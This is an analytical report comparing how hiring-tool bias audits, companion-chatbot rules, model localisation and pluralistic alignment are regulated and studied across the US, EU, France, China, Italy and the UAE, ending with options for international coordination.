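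When two countries test for unfairness differently, the conflict is easy to overlook because both statutes ban "unfair" tools. It appears only when an engineer calculates the tool's results, and it can come and go as the mix of applicants changes. In a conflict over evidence, the tool's ranking may be lawful in both countries, but the company cannot prove this to one regulator without breaking the other's rules.

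### The screening tool in New York, Munich and Paris

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio*, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, divided by the share for the group that does best.

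Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 330 of the men (55%) and 170 of the women (42.5%) score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 42.5/55, or about 0.77. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the employer can keep using the tool once it has published the figure. Even with a ratio of 1, the twenty highest-scoring applicants could all be men.

The company could fairly easily produce the figures for men and women in Munich or Paris, because EU data protection law does not treat a person's sex as especially sensitive. But race and ethnic origin are among its *special categories* of personal data, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. A company may use such data only if an exception applies.

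The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but a July 2026 amendment extended it to employers who use those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The European Union reasons in the amendment's preamble that bias can come from what a deployer does as well as from how a provider built the system. It also wants to let providers use the exception while they prepare for the high-risk duties.

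Under the new text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the company may use special categories of data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may not share the data with any other party or give them access. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, nevertheless argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for such data.

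The ban on access by other parties is hard to reconcile with New York's requirement for an independent auditor. The company could count the applicants in each group itself and give the auditor only the totals, which would identify nobody if the groups were large. But the auditor would then have to trust the company's counts, and checking them is a large part of an audit.

France is even more restrictive. In 2007 its Constitutional Council held that studies of diversity could use objective data but could not be based on people's ethnic origin or race, because the constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion. French labour law also limits employers to questions directly related to an applicant's ability to do the job. An employer in Paris who asked applicants their race, as many American employers do, would take a serious legal risk.

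It is unclear how far Article 4a would protect that employer. EU law normally overrides national law, but Article 4a's exception applies only when no other data would work. The AI Act also lets member states keep rules that better protect workers when employers use AI, as Osborne Clarke's text confirms. A French court might treat the limits on ethnic data as such a rule.

French courts do accept evidence from tests that send employers pairs of applications differing only in the applicant's name. The company could test its own tool the same way, by submitting each application once with a common French name and once with a North African one. It could do this without knowing any real applicant's origin. The test would reveal a penalty for the name but miss one for a postcode or school that many minority applicants share.

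This gap matters because EU law forbids both kinds of penalty. In *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*, Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022) explain that *direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* means using a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. They expect indirect discrimination to cover many more algorithmic cases than direct discrimination, and consider its legal test open-ended and hard to apply.

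American law makes a similar distinction between *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*, as *Polycentrism, not polemics?* (2025) points out. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. An order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue the employer for disparate impact. Since 1991 the Act has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, so the company cannot close a gap by adding points to one group's scores.

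Suppose the tool's impact ratio for women is 0.77 because it marks down career gaps. In New York, the employer has to publish the figure. In Munich, it may have to justify the penalty to a court. A US federal agency would probably not pursue the matter, but an American applicant still could. All these rules allow the company to remove the penalty for everyone, so it could use one version of the tool in both countries, but it could not easily use the same bias report.

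One employer can fall under both sets of rules. If a company in Berlin recruits for its New York office and ranks the applicants in Berlin, EU law applies because the employer is there, and New York City's law applies because the job is in New York. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' records, which solves the problem for the first year. After that, it would normally have to contribute its own records, perhaps as totals. Complying with both laws is awkward and legally uncertain, but they probably don't contradict each other.

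The French limits may keep applicants of North African origin from learning how the tool treats them. A French legislator could reasonably answer that a list of employees' races is dangerous whatever the employer intended.

### Companion chatbots in California and China

A companion chatbot is a program that acts as a user's friend, partner or confidant. California regulates these programs under *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025). China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the final text into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises it in English.

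| | California (SB 243) | China (2026 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it human, and always for known minors | Always |
| Reminders during long use | Every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours, for everyone |
| Virtual partners for minors | No ban, but measures against sexually explicit material | Banned |
| User at risk of suicide | Refer the user to a crisis service | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
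| Before launch | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and publish its details | File a safety assessment with the provincial regulator |
| Sanctions | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Suspension and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

In most of these differences, one rule is stricter than the other. A company could satisfy both laws by reminding every user every two hours that they are talking to a program and should take a break. It could also refuse to offer virtual partners to anyone under 18. These details may change, since Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions.

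The laws also differ in what they cover. SB 243 covers a chatbot that is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, while the Chinese rules cover services that *provide* continuing emotional interaction. Both exclude ordinary customer service. General assistants are harder to classify, because someone might use one for both spreadsheets and comfort even though its maker never meant it to be a companion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain uncertain about which general-purpose products SB 243 covers. The Chinese definition leaves much of the same judgement to providers, so a company could reasonably conclude that the same product is a companion in California but not in China.

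China also forbids providers to flatter or indulge users of any age so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted. SB 243 has no such rule for adults. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the two approaches, argues that American regulation treats AI as a value-neutral tool and lets users decide what relationship they want with it, while China builds social values into the design. This describes the difference in emphasis fairly, but letting adults decide for themselves also reflects a value, autonomy. California does not leave everything to users, since it requires a suicide protocol for people of all ages.

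The overlap test can lead to a version that is lawful everywhere but combines every government's restrictions and suits no particular group of users. For example, SB 243 doesn't require chatbots to discuss politics freely, so a company could lawfully offer Californians a chatbot that met all of China's content duties, though few Californians would want it.

An American company may not have to consider China's rules. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to extend to providers outside China because, unlike China's earlier rules on generative AI, they do not mention such providers.

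### Italy's action against Replika

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority used general data protection law to block Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. In May 2025, it announced that it had fined Luka €5 million (Italian Data Protection Authority, 2025). The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no age checks when the authority blocked the app, and the checks it added later were deficient.

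China and Italy both want providers to know how old their users are, but they differ on what else providers should collect. China requires providers to ask users for information such as a guardian or emergency contact, and to call that person if the user seems suicidal. In Italy, information that someone is suicidal is health data, so a provider needs a special justification to pass it on. The provider could ask for consent at registration, but EU law requires consent to be freely given, and it may not count as free if the provider turns away everyone who refuses.

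The company would probably make an emergency contact optional in Italy and compulsory in China. No single setting would clearly be lawful in both countries, but the company can use two because each rule covers different users.

### What companies do

When one version will not suit every market, a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, split the product or withdraw from a market. Suppose applying a strict European rule worldwide would cost the screening company €1 million a year in lost sales elsewhere, and maintaining a separate European version would cost €3 million. The company would follow the strict rule everywhere. If a separate version cost only €200,000, the company would split the product. If its European profits before these costs were only €150,000, less than either option would cost, it would leave Europe. Benefits and harms to applicants affect this calculation only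 if they also affect sales, fines or lawsuits.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term *Brussels effect* for the spread of EU rules through companies' own decisions. Bradford argues that it depends on a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, and customers who cannot easily move elsewhere. Making separate versions of the product for different markets must also cost more than it saves. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, for example, Microsoft announced that it would extend the regulation's main rights, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to its consumers worldwide. Microsoft bore the immediate cost of giving people in many countries rights that their own legislatures had not given them.

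A strict rule can also take opportunities away from people abroad who had no vote on it. If European law led the company to remove video interviews from its tool everywhere, an applicant in Osaka who interviews well but writes badly would lose a chance that Japanese law allows. The Brussels effect may be weaker for AI applications than for cars or chemicals, because software is often cheap to adjust for each country.

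LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, chose to split its product. In 2014 it opened a Chinese version that followed the country's censorship rules. In 2021 it replaced that version with InCareer, a job-listings app without a feed of users' posts, citing a more difficult operating environment and greater compliance requirements. It closed InCareer in 2023, citing competition and the economy. LinkedIn paid for the extra versions, and Chinese jobseekers lost access to the wider network and later to InCareer as well.

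China's new chatbot rules led several companies to withdraw characters that users had built in their apps. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut these characters down on the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used such characters.

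Users suffered much of the harm. Some had modelled a character on a dead relative or partner, and had about ten days' notice that it would disappear. Others had talked every day for two years to a character they regarded as a lover. Some parents, however, were relieved.

The final text bans virtual partners for minors but not for adults, so the companies faced an unclear rule against encouraging dependence rather than a contradiction. Removing the characters was the safest way to comply. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, sent users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang. Just Security notes that smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to less careful companies. These companies were Chinese and no border was involved, but a foreign company with a small Chinese business would have had even more reason to give up.

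Sometimes a regulator forces the decision. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. These changes presumably gave Italian users some protection.

A block can take effect long before a court decides whether the regulator was right. The Court of Rome annulled the authority's later decision against OpenAI in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Luka's appeal against its fine was pending when the authority announced the fine, so the Replika case is better evidence of what a regulator can do to a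 foreign chatbot than of what EU law requires.

### Real contradictions and mere expense

In nearly all the conflicts between the hiring and chatbot rules compared here, a company can use a common solution or treat each country's users differently. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a study of the accounts and credentials that AI systems use inside companies, calls the EU, American and Chinese frameworks "fundamentally incompatible" and refers to "irreconcilable conflicts" between them. Those descriptions are too strong for the hiring and chatbot rules.

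Standards do sometimes contradict each other, often over demands for information. Suppose the company stores an applicant's scoring records in Shanghai, and the applicant sues in New York. The American court can order the company to produce the records, because the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign ban on disclosure does not prevent such an order. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign court without official approval. If the court orders disclosure and the Chinese authorities refuse approval, the company must break one law or the other.

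The company could have avoided this contradiction by storing the records in New York. It would have less choice if the applicant lived in Shanghai and Chinese law required the data to stay in China.

The cost of compliance can keep a product out of a country as effectively as contradictory rules can. A large vendor can pay for a New York audit, a French test with paired names and a European file on bias. For a company with three engineers and one customer, an employer in Paris, the same work may cost more than the contract is worth. If the company withdrew, the employer would have to choose among larger vendors, whose tools may or may not treat applicants better. Governments can reduce these costs without agreeing on values, for example by accepting one another's test results. But an agreement about testing would not settle what the company should do with the records in Shanghai.

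## Adapting one application to each country

A company that sells different versions of an application in different countries must decide how deeply to change it. The screening company could change the settings around its model, the instructions it sends to the model, or the model's training. It could also build on a different model in each country. These are all forms of *localisation*, which means changing a system's behaviour to suit the language, law or customs of one place. Deeper changes usually cost more and are harder to check.

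### Settings and filters

The easiest changes don't alter the model. The company could vary how long it keeps logs or how it orders the list of applicants. It could also add a filter that removes information such as an applicant's date of birth before it reaches the model. An engineer can usually make such a change in a few days, test it directly and undo it if it causes trouble.

A filter misses whatever its makers didn't think to look for. If it deletes dates of birth but leaves the year an applicant finished school, the model can still work out their age. It may also delete too much. A filter for religion might remove a nurse's five years of work experience at a Catholic hospital. Filtering what a chatbot writes is even harder. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) points out that AI models are somewhat unpredictable and that users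 can *jailbreak* them, or get around their restrictions.

### Written instructions

Developers can also send the model written instructions with every request. The German version might include an instruction not to lower a score for a career gap spent caring for a relative, while the Japanese version might include notes on how to read a Japanese CV. The company pays a lawyer and a local expert to help draft the instructions, and pays for a little more computing with each request.

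The screening company shares control with the model's maker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: "root" rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's requests, and guidelines, which context alone can override. If the screening company used an OpenAI model, its instruction about carers would outrank a recruiter's request to penalise them, but OpenAI's root and system rules would outrank both.

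Instructions can fail without anyone noticing. In Pourdavood's test, a sentence about the user's country changed Claude's tone but hardly changed its advice. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models adopt the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models with similarly accurate outputs differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended policy. A model told to ignore career gaps could fail to do so and still do well on last year's applications because few of those applicants had one.

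### Further training

*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The company could show people in one country several answers to the same question, record which they prefer, and train the model to give similar answers more often. The company then does not have to repeat its instructions with each request.

Much of the cost is people's time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports paying between $28 and $90 an hour for such comparisons, depending on the country and the person's education. At those rates, 500 people working three hours each would cost between $42,000 and $135,000, not including computing or testing. The company would probably have to repeat some of the work whenever it moved to a newer model.

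Training can also teach the model the wrong thing. If German recruiters choose an answer because it is better written, the model learns about style rather than values. Nobody can read the changed parameters the way they could read an instruction, so the company has to rely on tests to find out what the model learned.

### National models

A country can instead build its own model. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, about 40% of them not in English. The data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. The developers also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" and used it during training to score the model's answers to controversial questions.

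Building a model gives a country control over the training data, and Apertus's makers published theirs so that outsiders could inspect it. But more than half of that data was in English, which is also the main training language of competing American models. A small team had to write the nation's values into the charter, which shows that a national model does not absorb them automatically.

Most countries cannot afford to build the strongest models. Albergotti notes that the United Arab Emirates has tried for years to develop models that are proficient in Arabic and reflect its culture, but that only the United States and China can build frontier models. An employer might therefore have to choose between a national model that handles local CVs well and a foreign one that reasons better.

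### OpenAI's policy on localisation

OpenAI offers governments an alternative to building their own AI systems. In May 2025, it announced "OpenAI for Countries", a programme to help build data centres abroad and provide citizens with a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). Partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's infrastructure project, and so support what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". They would get a localised product but still depend on an American supplier.

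OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out how far the adaptation may go. Its main example is a pilot in Estonia, where students use a version of ChatGPT that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI reported no results. The pilot is also an easy case, since few people would object to a chatbot that explains algebra the way a student's own teacher does.

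OpenAI has "red-line" principles that apply in every country. It says it will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. It also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion". A hiring tool that rejected nearly everyone from one minority might count as exclusion, but the policy gives customers no way to tell.

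OpenAI promises more for ChatGPT and its other consumer products, where localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires something to be left out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

The Model Spec of October 2025 says that localisation should never override any principle above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". ChatGPT can therefore leave facts out of an answer to comply with a national law, provided it tells the user that something is missing. This disclosure is much better for the user than a silent deletion, but the law still determines how much is left out.

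OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow these extra promises but does not require it. So the screening company could adapt its tool for each country without telling applicants, unless a law such as the EU's AI Act required it to tell them.

### What the October 2026 revision kept

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The exception for legal compliance is in the red-line section, so it presumably remains.

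Two changes to OpenAI's Model Spec could affect localisation. According to Mowshowitz, the explanation of root rules now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default of following relevant social norms. This default could make a model more polite by local standards without a separate version for each country. But the model would have to work out whose norms are relevant when, for example, a recruiter in Tokyo uses it to write to an applicant in Berlin.

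### The planned version for the UAE

The UAE is a harder case for the policy. In February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use. People familiar with the project expected the chatbot to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and said it might restrict content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

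The details were unsettled at the time, and the claim about the political line comes from a single unnamed person. It was clearer that OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model with further training, because retraining one from scratch would cost too much. The UAE would also keep the global version of ChatGPT, changed only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Under an earlier partnership, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the UAE was to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

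If the government's version followed an official line on a disputed subject, it would seem to change the balance of facts, which OpenAI forbids in its consumer products. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also pledges never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. But that pledge, too, is about products OpenAI provides directly, such as ChatGPT, and a chatbot for officials may not count as one. The red lines would still apply, but following an official line need not involve persecution or surveillance.

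### Three targets for a divided country

Even without pressure from a government, a developer who wants a model to reflect a country's values has to decide what to do when its people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible targets. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a particular outlook on request. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

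Suppose 70% of a country's people say employers should not penalize applicants for a career gap spent caring for a relative, and 30% say they should.

| Target | What the model answers |
|---|---|
| Show the range | Most people here say no, and a large minority say yes, with the reasons for each |
| Adopt a named outlook | Yes, if asked to reason as an employer who prizes unbroken service |
| Match the population | No in about 70 of 100 separate conversations, yes in about 30 |

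Ordinary training tends to produce a fourth result. If developers reward a model whenever it agrees with a person picked at random, a model that always says no succeeds 70% of the time. A model that matches the population succeeds less often, because its answer and the person's are both sometimes in the minority:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The reward therefore favours the model that never mentions the minority's view. Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that training towards an average preference treats disagreement as noise, and they present early evidence that standard methods make models' answers less representative of a population's spread of views.

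The best target depends on the application. If a job applicant asks a chatbot whether to explain a career gap, the full range of views is most useful, since the applicant doesn't know which view the employer holds. A researcher piloting a survey would want a model that matches the population. Matching the population works badly in a screening tool, because the tool would penalise carers in three cases out of ten and give two identical applicants different scores by chance. A steerable model suits screening best, since the employer can state a policy and an auditor can check whether the tool follows it.

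Every target still requires a value judgement. To show the range of reasonable answers, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. An answer with 30% support would clearly pass, but one with 3% might not, even if it were right. Presenting several views on a question that evidence has settled would create a false balance. Someone also has to decide which outlooks a steerable model may adopt, and the model may caricature the people it is supposed to represent. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

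Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can match a country's average answer exactly and still make large errors about groups within it. In the career-gap example, suppose half the population has cared for a relative, and 90% of carers say no, compared with 50% of everyone else. The national figure is 70%. A model that swapped the two groups' rates would also produce 70%. It would be wrong about each group by 40 percentage points, but a test of the national average would not reveal this.

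Researchers have studied some of these targets much more than others. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 had a clear enough target and reference population to classify, and none of those 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country. Most country-level work tries to make a model adopt a national outlook or match national figures. Methods for showing a range of views have improved, though. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several defensible views, whereas an earlier method combined the output of several models, each representing a different community.

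### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether existing training methods can teach a model different values. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 ordinary requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. Three answers expressed values that differed along lines such as the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the fourth was a model's default answer.

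People within each country varied widely. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models, and nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values when answering in English. The models' answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. GPT-4o labelled the values each answer expressed, and its labels agreed with the researchers' between 80% and 91% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the lean is probably real.

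This lack of variety also spoils the data that developers use for training. If two people tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, one might want an answer that affirms their faith and the other a secular one. Developers usually generate several answers from a model and ask people to choose, but if all the answers are secular, developers learn nothing about the believer's faith from that choice. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values.

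To fix this, they asked one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then tried four ways of steering two Llama models towards particular values: putting ten examples in the instructions, training on the preferred answers, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rewarding the model for beating a comparison answer. With ordinary sets of answers, no method worked well, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the more varied sets, the three training methods beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from about half.

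These win rates show that a model can learn a direction, such as "more traditional", but not that people in Brazil or India liked the result, because the same AI judge chose the preferred answers for training and scored the trained models. Zhang and colleagues used one judge for both to isolate the effect of the more varied answers, and do not recommend releasing a model trained towards only one such value.

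They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so a developer can see where people disagreed instead of recording one person's choice as the right answer.

### Re3Culture

A second dataset, Re3Culture, casts doubt on what such choices reveal. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in standard questionnaires about their values. The participants also chose realistic questions that they thought revealed something about their culture and, for each one, ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer. They did this once for themselves and once as they thought their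 community would.

The questionnaires were poor predictors of people's priorities in specific situations. When two values mattered, a person's answers predicted which one they would put first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. An AI system translated people's rankings into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the score. But people's priorities also changed with the subject. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and justice, but well below it in decisions about their own lives. A country's survey averages would therefore give a model little information about how people there want it to treat a career gap.

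Yao and colleagues also analysed an older dataset, PRISM, in which people explained why they preferred one answer to another. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, people mentioned agreeing with the answer's values in only 11.4% of their explanations, and helpfulness in 55.7%. A company that trained its tool on such choices might make it more helpful without making it fit Japanese values any better. Community Alignment partly avoids this problem because its answers differ more in their values and people explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

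Having a model play members of a culture would be cheaper than paying real people. Yao and colleagues tested such simulations with several kinds of model, including some with cultural training. Naming the culture helped, but small random samples of real people still matched the full group of participants more closely than the best simulations did. The simulations also varied too little. They generally resembled adults under 45 more than older adults and, in Singapore, the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

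### Whether nationality is the right unit

These results support the objection that nationality is a poor guide to a person's values. In Re3Culture, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306 on the researchers' scale, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. A tool trained on the typical Korean answer could suit a young woman in Seoul but misjudge what her grandfather thinks is fair.

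The model could instead adapt to each individual. That works for a private conversation, but hiring involves at least two people, and the applicant may object to how the recruiter prefers to treat career gaps. Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences are not enough to determine how a model should behave in social situations, because shared expectations also matter. A rejection letter that seems suitably direct in one country may seem rude in another, whatever the recruiter prefers.

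An application can reasonably use nationality to adapt its language, manners and legal compliance, because people in a country mostly share expectations about these. Nationality is a much weaker basis for choosing a side on an issue that divides the country 70 to 30.

### Censorship and minorities

A method that adds the Estonian curriculum to a chatbot could also add a government's version of history. Albergotti imagines a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a chatbot might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law. The message would be honest, but the user would lack the information and might be afraid to ask again. An unnamed political adviser told Computer Weekly that any existing UAE restriction on free speech would also apply to OpenAI.

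Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because some unrestricted models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Such models may help a determined dissident, but they would do less for a student who uses whichever chatbot the school provides.

Minorities can lose protection even without censorship. If a company trains its tool on the preferences of a country's recruiters, and most of them distrust applicants from a lower caste, the tool may learn to disfavor those applicants and still score well on a test of cultural fit. Simulated participants could make this worse because they represent smaller groups least well.

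The best reply to all these objections is that an unadapted model is not neutral either. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested all leaned the same way, though none was a national version. An applicant in Brazil or India who used one would get defaults that developers in another country had chosen or failed to notice. OpenAI similarly says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

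Refusing to adapt a model is also a choice, as the reply says, but that does not mean governments should choose the adaptations. Many Americans also preferred answers that the mostly American models rarely gave, so the mismatch exists within countries as well as between them. That is at least as good a reason to give people within each country more choice as it is to let governments choose for them. The screening company could follow each country's law, let employers set the policy on career gaps within that law, and show the setting to applicants. Applicants could then see which of the tool's judgements came from their country's law and which came from the employer.

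## Coordinating standards between countries

A company that adapts its screening tool to each country has to study every country's rules, test every version, and start again whenever a rule changes. Governments can remove some of that work by agreeing on shared principles, signing a treaty, adopting the same technical standards or accepting one another's tests.

| Instrument | What countries share | What it settles for the screening tool | What each state still decides |
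|---|---|---|---|
| Principles (OECD, UNESCO) | Aims | Applicants' interests count | What the aims require, and whether to make them law |
| Treaty (Council of Europe) | Duties on governments | Public employers must respect applicants' rights | How to bind private employers |
| Technical standards (ISO/IEC) | Terms, procedures, measures | How to describe and measure bias | How much bias is too much |
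| Mutual recognition of tests | Trust in each other's inspectors | Who may carry out a test | What the test has to show |

### Shared principles

Under the OECD's principles, people whom an AI system harms should be able to challenge its output. This includes a rejected job applicant, even though the employer is the system's customer. The principles don't specify how detailed an explanation the applicant should get or who should hear the challenge.

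UNESCO's Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted that text along with UNESCO's other members, but the Recommendation is not binding, and no court can rule on whether China complies with it. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

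National policies diverged despite agreement on principles. *Between Duty and Discipline* (2026) recounts that while international bodies were adopting their principles, the EU pursued binding regulation, and the United States and China tied AI to their economic and security goals. Still, the principles required little of countries and spread widely. China does not belong to the OECD, but as a G20 member it has endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

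### The Council of Europe's treaty

On 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature a binding treaty on AI called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among those that signed it that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland had signed by the following spring. A country must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

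The treaty requires governments to protect dignity, equality and privacy when they use AI, and to give people a way to complain. These duties would apply directly to a city council that used the screening tool. For private employers, each government can apply the treaty's duties or take other appropriate measures. One country could therefore pass a law on hiring tools, while another relied mostly on guidance.

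The treaty turns some shared aims into legal obligations but leaves most of the hard choices to each state. For example, a state must respect equality but can decide whether a penalty for career gaps violates it. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security. It has no court of its own, and governments report on their progress to a conference of member countries.

### Shared technical standards

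ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. *Governing Through Standards* (Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, 2024) examines how the two bodies' documents treat values. A report on ethical and social concerns recommends no particular set of values and lists questions for organisations to consider. A report on trustworthiness relies on the values of each system's stakeholders, and a standard on governance leaves the matter to senior management. The three documents therefore do not settle specific questions, such as whether a hiring system should count a career gap against an applicant.

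Standards that measure results address the dispute over values more directly. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and distinguishes between prescribing a procedure and prescribing a result. The ISO/IEC report on bias introduces performance expectations, but Schiff notes that such documents often don't set exact thresholds.

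It may be best for an international standard to specify only how to measure AI systems and let each country set its own limits. An expert quoted by Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas thinks that a standard cannot define what is good or bad, but that the whole world might agree on how to measure a system's fairness, transparency or privacy. This is too optimistic about fairness, because the choice of measure already favours one group's complaint. But if the standard required several measures, laboratories in Munich and Osaka would get the same figures from the same records, and Germany and Japan could set different limits.

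Someone would still have to decide which groups to compare and what "suitable" means. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for advanced AI in general. International standards can add detail to national rules and help products move between jurisdictions, but it is unclear what should be standardised, when, and by whom.

Governments can also refer to an international standard in their own laws. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* recommends this and gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example. The European Commission's rejection of that standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management shows a limit of this approach, which works only if terms like "risk" have roughly the same meaning in the law and the standard.

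### Mutual recognition

Under a typical mutual recognition agreement, an approved laboratory in one country may test products against another country's rules. A German laboratory could check a radio against American limits, so the manufacturer would not have to send it to the United States. Both countries keep their own limits, so neither has to accept the other's values.

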